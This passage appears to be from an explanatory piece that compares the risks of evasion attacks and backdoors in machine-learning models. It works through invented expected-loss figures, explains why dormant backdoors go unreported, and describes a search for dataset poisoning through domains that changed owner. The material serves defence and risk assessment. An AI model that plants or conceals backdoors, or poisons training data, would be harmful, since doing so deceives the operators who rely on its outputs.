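The marketplace should defend against evasion first, and the factory against backdoors. A laboratory comparison of success rates would have missed this difference, because the backdoor succeeds 90% of the time in both places and evasion succeeds more often at the factory than at the marketplace. Evasion has the higher success rate at the factory because the factory's model is public, which gives an attacker the weights, but the weights are of little use to an attacker who can't reach the cameras.

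Both rankings can change. If the marketplace began training on users' uploads and the chance of a planted backdoor rose to 5%, the expected loss from backdoors would also be $4,500. If the factory's attacker had chosen a trigger that never occurs on ordinary packaging, they would have to get it past the same barriers that stop evasion. The probability of access would then be 1% of 0.1%, the expected loss would fall to $1.80, and evasion would be the larger risk at the factory too.

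An average also doesn't show whether a loss is steady or rare and disastrous. The marketplace loses $5,000 in nine years out of ten. The factory loses money to a backdoor in only one year out of 200, but that year it loses $180,000, which a small company might not survive.

The 1% chance that a downloaded model contains a backdoor is an assumption, and it is the hardest figure to replace with real data because none of the surveys or case studies measures it.

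### Why a lack of reported backdoors proves little

A successful evasion attack causes at least one wrong answer. The operator may miss it or take it for an ordinary mistake, but an investigator who has kept the input can examine it later. A backdoor causes no wrong answers until the attacker triggers it, and the attacker may wait years to do so or use it only once.

A survey can miss backdoors because companies can only report the ones they discover. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of companies use a backdoored model and each of them has a 2% chance of discovering it. On average, one company in 1,000 could then report a backdoor. A survey of 139 companies would include about seven with a backdoored model, but there would be an 87% chance that none reported one.

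Many companies have also been poorly equipped to notice attacks on their models. In interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues, 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and most security engineers could not detect or respond to such attacks. Evasion attacks go unreported for this reason too, but dormant backdoors are harder to notice because they cause no errors.

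Looking for traces of the attack gives better evidence than waiting for complaints. Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed owner and begun to serve different images since a dataset was released. In the 2018 dataset, they checked every domain that hosted more than 10 images and found one match, owned by a domain-name speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, at least 175 million images had changed, so they examined a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found none that looked malicious.

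That search could have found a poisoner even if no backdoor had ever been triggered. But it covered only two datasets and one method of attack, and its last download of LAION-400M was in August 2022. An attacker who had broken into a website without buying its domain would not have matched the pattern it looked for.
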